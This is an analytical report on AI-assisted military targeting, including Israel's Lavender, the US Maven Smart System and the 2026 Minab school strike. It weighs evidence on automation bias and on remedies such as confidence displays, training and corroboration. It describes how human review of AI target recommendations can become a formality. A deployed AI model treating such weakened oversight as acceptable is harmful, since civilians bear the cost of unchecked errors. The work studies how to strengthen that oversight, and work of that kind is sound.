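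The best-known claims about Lavender come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers interviewed by the magazine +972 for a report in April 2024. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that reviewers might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

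If the officers' figures are accurate, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or less than a month of eight-hour days. Checking that the person is a man could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

Citing a 2024 Washington Post report, Kahn and colleagues later wrote that the early claim that reviewers had only seconds was likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote without examining the evidence, so it is better to treat it as a competing account than as a correction.

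The difference matters for deciding whether anyone trusted the software too much. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90 on a system like Lavender, and 95% of them are fighters. Another 10,000 score between 80 and 90, and 70% of them are fighters. If commanders lower the cut-off from 90 to 80, the number of wrong names rises from 500 to 3,500, even if every officer involved understands the scores perfectly. Accepting a 70% chance that a target is a fighter means treating a wrong strike as at most about 2.3 times as bad as a missed fighter, which many people would consider indefensible. Their objection would be to how the commanders valued civilian lives, and better-calibrated trust in the software would not answer it.

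Both accounts could be true. Commanders could lower the cut-off and also leave too little time for review, and the lack of time would make it harder to discover the consequences of the lower cut-off.

### How the Maven Smart System proposes targets

The American military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built. Military Times says it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. During the 2026 war with Iran, it also included Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for attacking them.

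Other accounts give the language model a smaller role. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, states that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, unnamed sources said that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The accounts may differ partly because people call a building a "target" whether software has proposed it, an officer has nominated it or a commander has approved it.

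Military Times also cites Defense Department data indicating that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time. The figure could be the share of objects present that Maven correctly identifies, or the share of its reports that are correct. Without knowing how the department measured it, a commander could not work out how much to trust a Maven report. Neither measure would apply to a building that the software took from an existing list, because the building's label would have come from the list.

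### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Before the war, the 18th Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that can command several divisions, tried Maven in a series of exercises. Emelia Probasco studied the corps's experience for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2024. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of her findings, the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100 with only twenty people. It performed comparably to a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand support staff.

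Two thousand divided by twenty is also 100, so the saving in time may be the same as the saving in staff. Either would be impressive, but comparing an exercise with a war is only useful to the extent that their conditions are similar. Exercise planners usually know where the targets are and whether people live nearby, while the cell in 2003 faced an enemy who was trying to mislead it. Speed and staff numbers are also poor measures of how many wrong targets each group proposed.

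When two thousand people work on targets, some of them can re-examine the photographs if the first result looks odd. A staff of twenty can do this for only a small share of the targets, so they have to accept most of what Maven shows them whether they trust it or not. Exercises could help them learn which results to recheck, if somebody tells them afterwards which ones were wrong.

### Speed in the war with Iran

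The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March. Al-Monitor (2026), citing figures from a Washington think tank, reports that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said publicly that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also credit Maven with identifying the most important targets and helping to choose weapons. These claims describe how the military used the software. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well it had performed, and the outlet was inferring when it said that Maven must have been central to the pace of the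 strikes.

How many targets came from the software is also uncertain. Military Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of coordinates on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives roughly 1,000 suggested targets, but that may be the number that American forces hit rather than the number that the software proposed. According to the Israeli army, Israel and the United States had spent "thousands of hours" building target lists before the war, so much of the first day's targeting probably predated that day's software output.

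### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 in the morning on 28 February, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American forces were attacking an adjacent compound belonging to the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A UN-backed fact-finding mission estimated that 157 people died, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, including 168 children.

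The building's history is the best-documented part of the case because anyone with the satellite images can check it. The school was once inside the military compound. Between 2013 and 2016, it was walled off from the compound and given its own entrances. A play area is visible by 2017 and painted murals by 2018. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, reports that the school also had a website and appeared in a local business listing with a photograph of its sign. An image from December 2025 seems to show people gathered in the yard.

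Officials briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The agency had coded the school as a military target. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who also believed the data were out of date. A US official gave the Washington Post a similar explanation.

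Old data do not fully explain the mistake, however. According to The Decoder, the Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to 2019, after the wall, the entrances, the play area and the murals appeared. If so, either nobody looked carefully at that part of the picture, or people who already believed the building was military saw what they expected. American planners had made the opposite mistake near Son Tay, where their maps labelled a compound full of troops as a school.

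According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst recorded the changes to the building in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Other people later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complains that the military kept revalidating the school as a target and asks how analysts are supposed to report such concerns. The letter is not firsthand evidence of the reviews.

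A human source had given the right answer, using pictures from a non-human source, but the people choosing targets never saw the note and so could not judge whether to trust it. The planners of the Son Tay raid were in a similar position while the CIA concealed its official in Hanoi.

### Warnings that commanders passed over

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained alerts that old information needed to be checked again, and that senior commanders had set them aside. The report cited three unnamed sources, according to Aydogan's summary in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026). Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and thought that the decision had contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit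 Iranian school*.

Analysts had reportedly begun with mobile and more dangerous targets and left fixed sites until last. This order makes some sense because a missile launcher, unlike a naval base, can move overnight. But fixed sites can change use. If one in 200 does so each year, about 5% will have changed after ten years, or around 20 in a list of 400. The warning would be the only sign that any of those 20 needed another look.

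The alerts may also have lost their effect because there were so many of them. Much of the intelligence for the opening targets was more than ten years old, so a large share of the records could have carried the same warning. A commander who saw it on most of his list might stop noticing it, as people do with a sensor that often gives false alarms. But these alerts were accurate, because the records were old even if most of the buildings had not changed, so ignoring them was a form of under-reliance on the software.

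Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten members to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that officials later restored a handful of posts. A larger team might have pressed for recent photographs of the school, but nobody can know whether commanders in a hurry would have listened.

The military has been slow to examine the case. CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that by early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the third stage of its usual review, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. His sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The investigator submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it because, the official said, failures going back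 years needed further study. Cohen's sources said only a few officers could see the interviews. Staff who were still choosing targets therefore had little chance to learn which of their sources had been wrong.

Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon still had not published them in late October.

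### Who nominated the school, and what the software did

The public evidence does not show who or what put the school on the first day's target list. That choice involved several steps, which different people may have taken years apart. Someone first recorded the compound as military, a person or software selected that record for the opening attack, officers converted it into coordinates, and a commander approved the target.

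The building was probably put on a target list long before Maven. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if it was not already on one, and warned against assuming that the software had found it. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that Central Command would have kept a long-standing list of targets in Iran. Both were inferring from how the military normally works. But the Post also reported that staff had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and it could not establish whether the school was among them. Its sources also disagreed about what the record called the building. One said a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area.

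The evidence about the later selection is more recent and less direct. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. This is compatible with the former official's account, because software could recommend a building simply by ranking an existing record highly. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but nobody has publicly identified the officer who approved the strike.

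Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own unnamed sources and argued that software might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. In September, however, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg, as relayed by Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

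The March and September accounts can both be right. The error could have started in a database that people maintained by hand, and staff could then have failed to check for it because they assumed that Maven would flag any errors. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in defending its product, but its reply raises a fair question about what staff had been told Maven would check. After the strike, according to Bloomberg's source, Palantir built new tools to look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven had not done this before, or had not done it well.

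| Claim about Minab | Who supports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A wall separated the school from the base by 2016 | Several independent examinations of satellite images | Outside inference that others can check |
| An American missile hit the school | Officials briefed on the inquiry, and analysts of video and images | Unnamed sources and outside inference |
| The targeting data were out of date | Officials speaking to several news organisations | Unnamed sources |
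| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | People familiar with the inquiry | Unnamed sources, whose account a senator repeats |
| Commanders disregarded warnings about old data | Three people who spoke to CNN | Unnamed sources |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old data | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Unnamed sources |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg, as other outlets report it | Second-hand, with no public record |
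| The software was not at fault | Palantir | Statement by an interested party |
| People make every final decision to strike | Admiral Cooper | Official statement about general practice |

These claims have less independent confirmation than four articles might suggest, because the articles rest largely on two sets of interviews. Aydogan and Straight Arrow News relay CNN's interviews, while Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) relay Bloomberg's. Some of the same officials may have spoken to both CNN and Bloomberg. The New Indian Express adds that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

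The UN-backed mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. This is the most formal public finding about the case. It concerns whether the strikes were lawful and does not depend on whether analysts used algorithmic tools.

### The radar at Port Shuaiba

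The following day, 1 March, six American soldiers died when an Iranian drone hit their command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait. Misplaced reliance on a sensor that reported nothing may have played a part. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) carries an Associated Press account of the Army's report, which the agency obtained in December.

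Soldiers had been in bunkers since seven that morning. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. The Army found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected it, and no alarm sounded.

The Army's reason for the all-clear is not public. Officers might have given it because the radar showed nothing, though radar may well miss a small drone. They might instead have had a report that the attack was over, or decided that soldiers could not stay in bunkers all day. The case would illustrate over-reliance only if officers gave the all-clear because the radar showed nothing and had reason to know that this was weak evidence of safety.

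Soldiers had also warned about the danger, and they told the agency that commanders had ignored their concerns about a wooden-sided building with little protection from drones. The Army's report concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent casualties, although some of the sworn statements in it point to shortcomings. Planners had judged that a commercial port would deter Iran from attacking, which could have led them to discount the soldiers' warnings whatever they thought of the radar.

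### Whether human approval is a real check

The military's case rests first on the approval process before a strike. The former senior defence official said that staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. The process is the same whether a person or a program proposed the target. Cooper argues that software sifts the data so that these people can make better decisions sooner, and that they always decide what to shoot and when.

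The pace of the strikes does not by itself refute him, because staff can review a fixed target weeks before anyone attacks it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but in three working weeks 50 analysts could spend six hours on each. The 86 seconds would matter only for targets that staff first examined that day, or for a commander who tried to review the whole list himself.

Reported weaknesses in the earlier review count against the military. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the speed and scale of the campaign may have kept older targets from receiving updated vetting. The Decoder reports that a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence is optional, and that it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a war. Jack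 Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. His criticism carries extra weight because he helped bring AI into American targeting, though he had no part in this decision.

Critics think the problem goes beyond one headquarters. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) argues that a person who approves a target after software has framed the choice and shortened the time to decide may never really judge it. Gupta cites University of Pennsylvania research in which people followed a wrong AI assistant about three-quarters of the time, and a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow it. The participants were not officers selecting targets. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 8% of the relevant trials, but they had a different task and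 a different kind of adviser. Neither experiment gives a rate that would apply to Central Command.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western forces cannot target at the speed AI allows while keeping their present form of oversight. He wants governments to redesign that oversight and agree which judgements must stay with people. In British practice, he explains, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still turn an ally or a neighbouring village against the campaign, and judging that risk can take longer than finding the target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval might not be enough.

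More time would have helped at Minab only if people had used it to check sources other than the database entry, which labelled the site as military. A clerk with recent satellite pictures and a map search might have found the school in five minutes. Three levels of approval can all miss an error if every reviewer relies on the same record, so reviewers need independent information as well as time to examine it.

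A commander can rightly approve a well-checked target in a minute, just as a surgeon can reasonably accept a blood test without repeating it. But he has to know who checked the target and what they looked at. At Minab, officers at Central Command may have assumed that the DIA had verified the building, while the DIA may have assumed that Central Command would check old data before using them. The Times reported that investigators were still trying to find out who should have caught the error.

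### Why a bad strike does not establish automation bias

People have made this kind of mistake without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Oman Observer recalls that George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that database upkeep had suffered as his workforce became overstretched, an explanation that could largely apply to Minab as well.

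A large campaign will also produce some bad strikes even if nobody relies too much on software. Suppose staff who check Maven properly still approve a wrong target 0.5% of the time, and staff who trust it too much do so 1% of the time. Over 1,000 targets, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 99.3% for the careful staff and almost 100% for the others. Learning that one such strike happened should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of which staff approved the targets. The total number of wrong strikes would be more informative, since the careful staff would average about five and the others about ten. But outsiders may hear only about the wrong strikes that killed many people.

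Error rates can also mislead in the military's favour. If an older method produced 100 targets a day with 1% wrong, and a newer one produces 1,000 with 0.5% wrong, the newer method halves the error rate but hits five wrong targets a day instead of one. An official could truthfully describe the software as an improvement while many more civilians died.

Gupta accepts that Maven may not have nominated the school, but still treats the episode as a sign that people give AI output too much weight. To support that conclusion, he would need evidence that people relied on the software when they would otherwise have looked further. If commanders knew that the data were old and attacked anyway to save time, as CNN's sources said, they knowingly took a risk, which may be recklessness rather than undue trust in AI.

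Bloomberg's sources offer better evidence of automation bias because they described what staff expected Maven to do. If their account is accurate, at least some people skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. But the officials were explaining a disaster after it happened, and a headquarters may find it more comfortable to blame excessive faith in a product than to blame its commanders. Their account also doesn't establish how many people shared the expectation, or whether any of them handled the record for the school.

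Records of what staff opened on their screens would be much stronger evidence. Investigators could compare old target records that reached staff through Maven with similar records that reached them by other routes before the same deadline. If staff had looked at recent pictures for only 20% of the Maven records but 60% of the others, that would suggest Maven had discouraged checking. If the share was 20% in both groups, the haste of the opening attack would be the more likely explanation.

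## Tests of measures to correct reliance

If some staff at Central Command skipped checks because they expected Maven to catch old data, telling them what Maven actually checked might have been enough to correct this. Other remedies change what the display shows, how people train or the order in which they work. To find out whether a remedy works, researchers have to count how often people still follow wrong advice and how often they now reject good advice, because asking people whether they trust the system doesn't measure either.

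### How a cure for over-reliance can backfire

Suppose an analyst has to say whether each of 1,000 vehicles is a missile launcher. Working alone, she is right 70% of the time. Her software is right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers. They disagree about 360 vehicles. The software is right about 255 of these and she is right about the other 105. If she switches to the software's answer in 90% of the disagreements where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, she gets about 867 vehicles right.

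Her commander then warns her about automation bias. When she and the software disagree, she now switches to its answer in 70% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. She abandons a correct answer about 32 times instead of 63, but she also rejects 51 more good corrections, so her total of correct answers falls to 847.

The warning may still be worthwhile if following wrong advice destroys a house and rejecting good advice only causes a delay. With these figures, the warning reduces total harm if following wrong advice is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. A commander could not make that comparison if the experiment reported only the drop from 63 to 32.

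### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Soldiers can carry a combat identification aid that sends a radio query to a person or vehicle, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If the aid receives no reply, it displays "unknown", which can mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose equipment has failed.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people do a simulated identification task with and without an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed. This is good evidence that disclosure improved reliance, though willingness to shoot does not measure how many friendly soldiers were spared. Participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability were related to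 their trust in it but not directly to how much they relied on it, so a soldier may know how reliable an aid is and still not act on that knowledge.

A single figure can also mislead soldiers, because the chance that someone marked "unknown" is hostile depends on the share of hostile people in the area. Suppose transponders work on 90% of friendly soldiers. If half the people a patrol meets are hostile and the rest are friendly, someone the aid marks "unknown" is hostile about 91% of the time. If only one in ten is hostile, the figure is 53%. A soldier who had learned the 91% figure in training would be far too ready to shoot on a patrol where the correct figure was 53%.

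Disclosure may also help people who work with several aids. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of 60 command-and-control teams, each consisting of one person and two software agents. Operators' knowledge of the agents' reliability affected team performance and how often the operators corrected bad recommendations. Experienced operators accepted fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones. The researchers were interested in systematic failures, which recur under the same conditions. Warnings can describe these failures best because they can name the conditions, so telling an operator that an aid is "unreliable in fog" is more useful than saying it is "90% reliable".

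Measuring a system's reliability can take months, and its software may change in the meantime. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer makes sense for language models, because they do many tasks and keep changing. It cites a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but a planner would still need a reliability figure for the specific model and task.

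### Showing confidence case by case

A display can show how confident a system is in its current advice. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with pilots in a flight simulator. A neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, helped the pilots detect ice on the aircraft and choose a response. Some pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the display judged the system's accuracy better, had fewer stalls caused by ice, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was wrong.

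The pilots flew better, which is stronger evidence than a rise in trust. But a pilot who responds wrongly to ice soon finds out, while an intelligence analyst who makes a mistake often doesn't, and so has fewer chances to learn how reliable a score of 80% is.

People may also respond to a system's confidence when its accuracy does not justify it. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people advice on a target-detection task from an "expert" or "novice" aid with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. Participants were more willing to comply with a highly confident expert. This greater compliance is an improvement only if such an aid is right more often.

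Other experiments have had mixed results. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a 2011 study by Lim and Dey, in which showing people that a system was highly uncertain about its input could sharply reduce their trust. In a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when people also knew the model's overall accuracy. Someone who knows that a model is 90% accurate may see no need to check its confidence in each case.

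Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested a cue that appeared only when a person's behaviour suggested that they trusted the system too much or too little. In their 2020 study, every version of the cue improved calibration compared with no cue. Occasional cues require less attention than a permanent display, but the software must be able to detect when reliance is wrong. Researchers can program this in for a laboratory experiment, but software used in a war would need an accurate estimate of its own error rate while an enemy was trying to change that rate.

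A confidence score also applies only to the question the software was used to answer. At Minab, software could have correctly assigned high confidence to the finding that a photograph showed a walled building, but officers could not have learned from that score who was inside.

### Explanations that people can check

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI's reasoning help people catch its errors. Participants classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and their final answers were no better than when they saw only the AI's confidence. Dzindolet's students likewise kept more trust in the contrast detector once they knew why it erred, even when that trust was unwarranted.

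Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had better results with mazes in 2023, finding that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided but the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. The ease of checking may account for much of the difference between the two studies. A person can see that a line through a maze crosses a wall, but to check a sentence about why a review sounds positive, they still have to judge the review themselves.

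For an intelligence report, the easiest explanation to check is often the evidence itself. If the report included the photograph with its date and an outline around the part the software matched, an analyst could notice that the image was seven years old or that the software had matched a painted mural. This could also save time, because the analyst would not have to search for the original. A paragraph of fluent argument would take longer to check, because the analyst would have to find every source behind it.

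Fluency can make a wrong answer look like expert work. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, describes an experiment in which non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from genuine expertise. He also relays a CNN investigation of an incident during the 2026 war with Iran, in which an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when an official looked more closely and found the mistake.

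The report's format probably made the error harder to catch, because readers are used to such reports containing an analyst's own judgement. Marking the sentences that came from software would take the writer a few seconds, and the next reader would then know which ones to check, though not which were false.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Trainers can let people see an aid fail before they have to depend on it. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis than those who had not. The experiment is weaker evidence that they would reject a wrong diagnosis, since a person can check the relevant readings and still believe the aid.

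The extra checking takes time on every case, including the many in which the aid is right. Trainers can also show too many failures. If an aid fails once in five exercises but once in fifty real cases, trainees may leave the course expecting ten times as many errors as they will meet. Besides studying failures, they would need to practice with the aid at its usual error rate and see some cases in which overruling it was the mistake. The West Point experiment did not assign anyone to training, so it did not test whether a course like this works.

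*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data that researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center collected from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop wargame to live firing. The weapons included armed drones and a four-legged robot that carries a gun. At one exercise, 11 members of a platoon answered questions about trust before and after training on a drone, and again after each of two levels of mock battle. Researchers also spent a month with soldiers and recorded them with body cameras as they planned, fought and reviewed what had happened.

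One event was close to an experiment on failure. The researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups, whose drones dropped training rounds with varying success. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers managed to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. Soldiers who have watched the equipment break know something about it that they would not have learned from a demonstration.

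Mezzacappa and colleagues describe their methods but do not report whether trust became better calibrated or decisions improved. They also doubt their questionnaire, in which soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as covering a flank. Some questions covered two things at once. When the team analysed the answers from three events, one group of questions reflected whether the weapon followed the mission plan, another how dangerous it was, and a third how it compared with a soldier. A fourth group was hard to interpret. An average of all the answers would therefore be a poor measure of trust. The recordings may be more useful, because they show what soldiers did when a drone behaved oddly.

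Training also has to preserve the skills people need to notice an error. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping users of AI tools mentally sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official suggested that this was because of the urgency of deployment. Regular practice without the software would take up working hours each month and would help only when the software was wrong or unavailable.

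### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another remedy is to have people commit to their own answer first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with about 200 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which suggests that busy staff would look for ways around them.

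In Dzindolet's experiments, students who answered first tended to stick with their own answers, even when the program was far better. Officers who have written down an assessment may also feel that changing it looks weak. A staff could reduce this pressure by keeping first answers private and having a second person compare them with the software's. The staff could then re-examine the cases where the two disagree, without automatically accepting either answer.

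Making a judgment before seeing the software's output takes as long as doing the work without software, which removes much of the reason for having it. A staff could reserve this step for the most dangerous targets and a random sample of the rest. The time software saves leaves some room for these checks. At the African Lion exercise in Morocco, a US Army officer described a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. "We did it in three minutes," he told reporters in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). A ten-minute check would have brought the total to 13 minutes, about a tenth of the old time.

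The work is harder to staff in a large campaign. Ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets comes to 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The whole Maven cell in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises was about that size, so a headquarters that has already cut its staff to match the software's speed could not do the work.

### Requiring a second source

Independent corroboration is a long-standing check on a doubtful source, but it has a drawback. In the earlier example of a town with 1,000 buildings, 50 of them command posts, the staff would act only when a resident confirmed the camera's identification.

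| Rule for acting | Command posts identified, out of 50 | Ordinary buildings wrongly identified, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports a command post | 45 | 95 |
| The camera and an independent resident agree | 27 | 14 |
| They agree, but aerials on roofs fool both | 27 | 43 |

When the resident is independent of the camera, the staff wrongly identifies 81 fewer buildings but overlooks 23 command posts instead of five. If the two sources share a weakness, the staff misses just as many command posts but avoids far fewer wrong identifications. The rule therefore replaces over-reliance on the camera with under-reliance, which a commander should want before a strike but perhaps not before raising the alert.

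The staff can recover some of the lost command posts by looking again when a report is unconfirmed. This takes another flight or another day, during which a mobile headquarters may leave. For a fixed site such as the school at Minab, waiting a day for a recent photograph would usually have little downside.

### Searching for evidence against a hunch

Software can also produce a large number of supporting items that look like corroboration. Andrew Moore, whom US Central Command had appointed as its first adviser on AI, warned of this in an interview in late 2026. Intelligence Community News lists his earlier posts as director of Google Cloud AI and dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. In his example, someone suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby has a military connection. He asks an AI system for evidence that he is right and seconds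 later has 15,000 supporting items, but the house may still be the wrong target.

This account comes from the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news outlet that republished an article from the Fars news agency. Both have an interest in discrediting the American military, but the argument is still sound. The software doesn't have to invent anything to mislead a user who asked it to collect only what agreed with him.

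Even thousands of supporting items may be weak evidence that fighters use a house. Suppose a search would turn up 15,000 such items for 95% of the houses fighters use and 90% of those they do not. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so by Bayes' rule the search result would raise a 5% probability that fighters use the house to only 5.3%. Many of the items may also be circular reporting from one original source.

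When software returns thousands of items suggesting that a house is military, a staff could test the result by running the same search on ten ordinary houses in the same district. If each of them also yields thousands of items, the first result is almost no evidence that the house is military. The staff could also ask the software for the best evidence that the house is civilian, and trace the most important items back to their origins. The extra searches take seconds, though reading the results might take half an hour. According to the Young Journalists Club, Moore thinks the speed of AI should give people more time for judgement, and he wants them to be able to inspect the chain of evidence.

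Formal methods for seeking contrary evidence have a less encouraging record. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. In a 2019 experiment, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. The experiment did not involve AI, but it is a reason to test any such checklist before requiring it. A comparison search is simpler, and it is harder to do half-heartedly, but so far the case for it is based on arithmetic.

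### Keeping a record of hits and errors

A staff could learn how far to trust a source by recording each report, what the staff did about it and what later proved true. An entry takes a minute or two to write, but finding out what was true takes much longer, and a short record gives only a rough estimate of how often the source is right. If 14 of a camera's 20 checked reports were right, its long-run share of correct reports could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 140 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%.

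Misses are harder to count. In the town of 1,000 buildings, the camera gives no report on 860, and five of those are command posts. If patrols searched 100 of the 860 at random, they would more likely than not find none and might conclude that the camera missed nothing. It takes less effort to hide some friendly vehicles and count how many the camera finds. The staff would have to repeat this as the weather changed, and the enemy's camouflage might be better than theirs.

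The main advantage of records over warnings is that they can correct errors in both directions, showing when officers overruled a good sensor as well as when they followed a bad one. If the log listed only bad strikes, officers would learn only to fear the software, so it must also include the officers' own judgements and the cases in which nobody acted.

### Rules and the people to apply them

Some of these measures appear in official commitments. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. One provision calls on them to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. The provision also mentions only over-reliance, so a state could meet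 it with a course that taught officers to reject good advice.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, has more force within the American military. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training, realistic testing, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. But the directive governs weapons and mostly doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a person, so a headquarters could comply fully and still have no procedure for checking Maven's recommendations.

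The Young Journalists Club reported that Anna Mysyshyn, who studies AI governance, told a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026 that an approval button does not prove effective control. Limiting the number of cases per reviewer would do more to ensure control than requiring another approval, but it would slow decisions.

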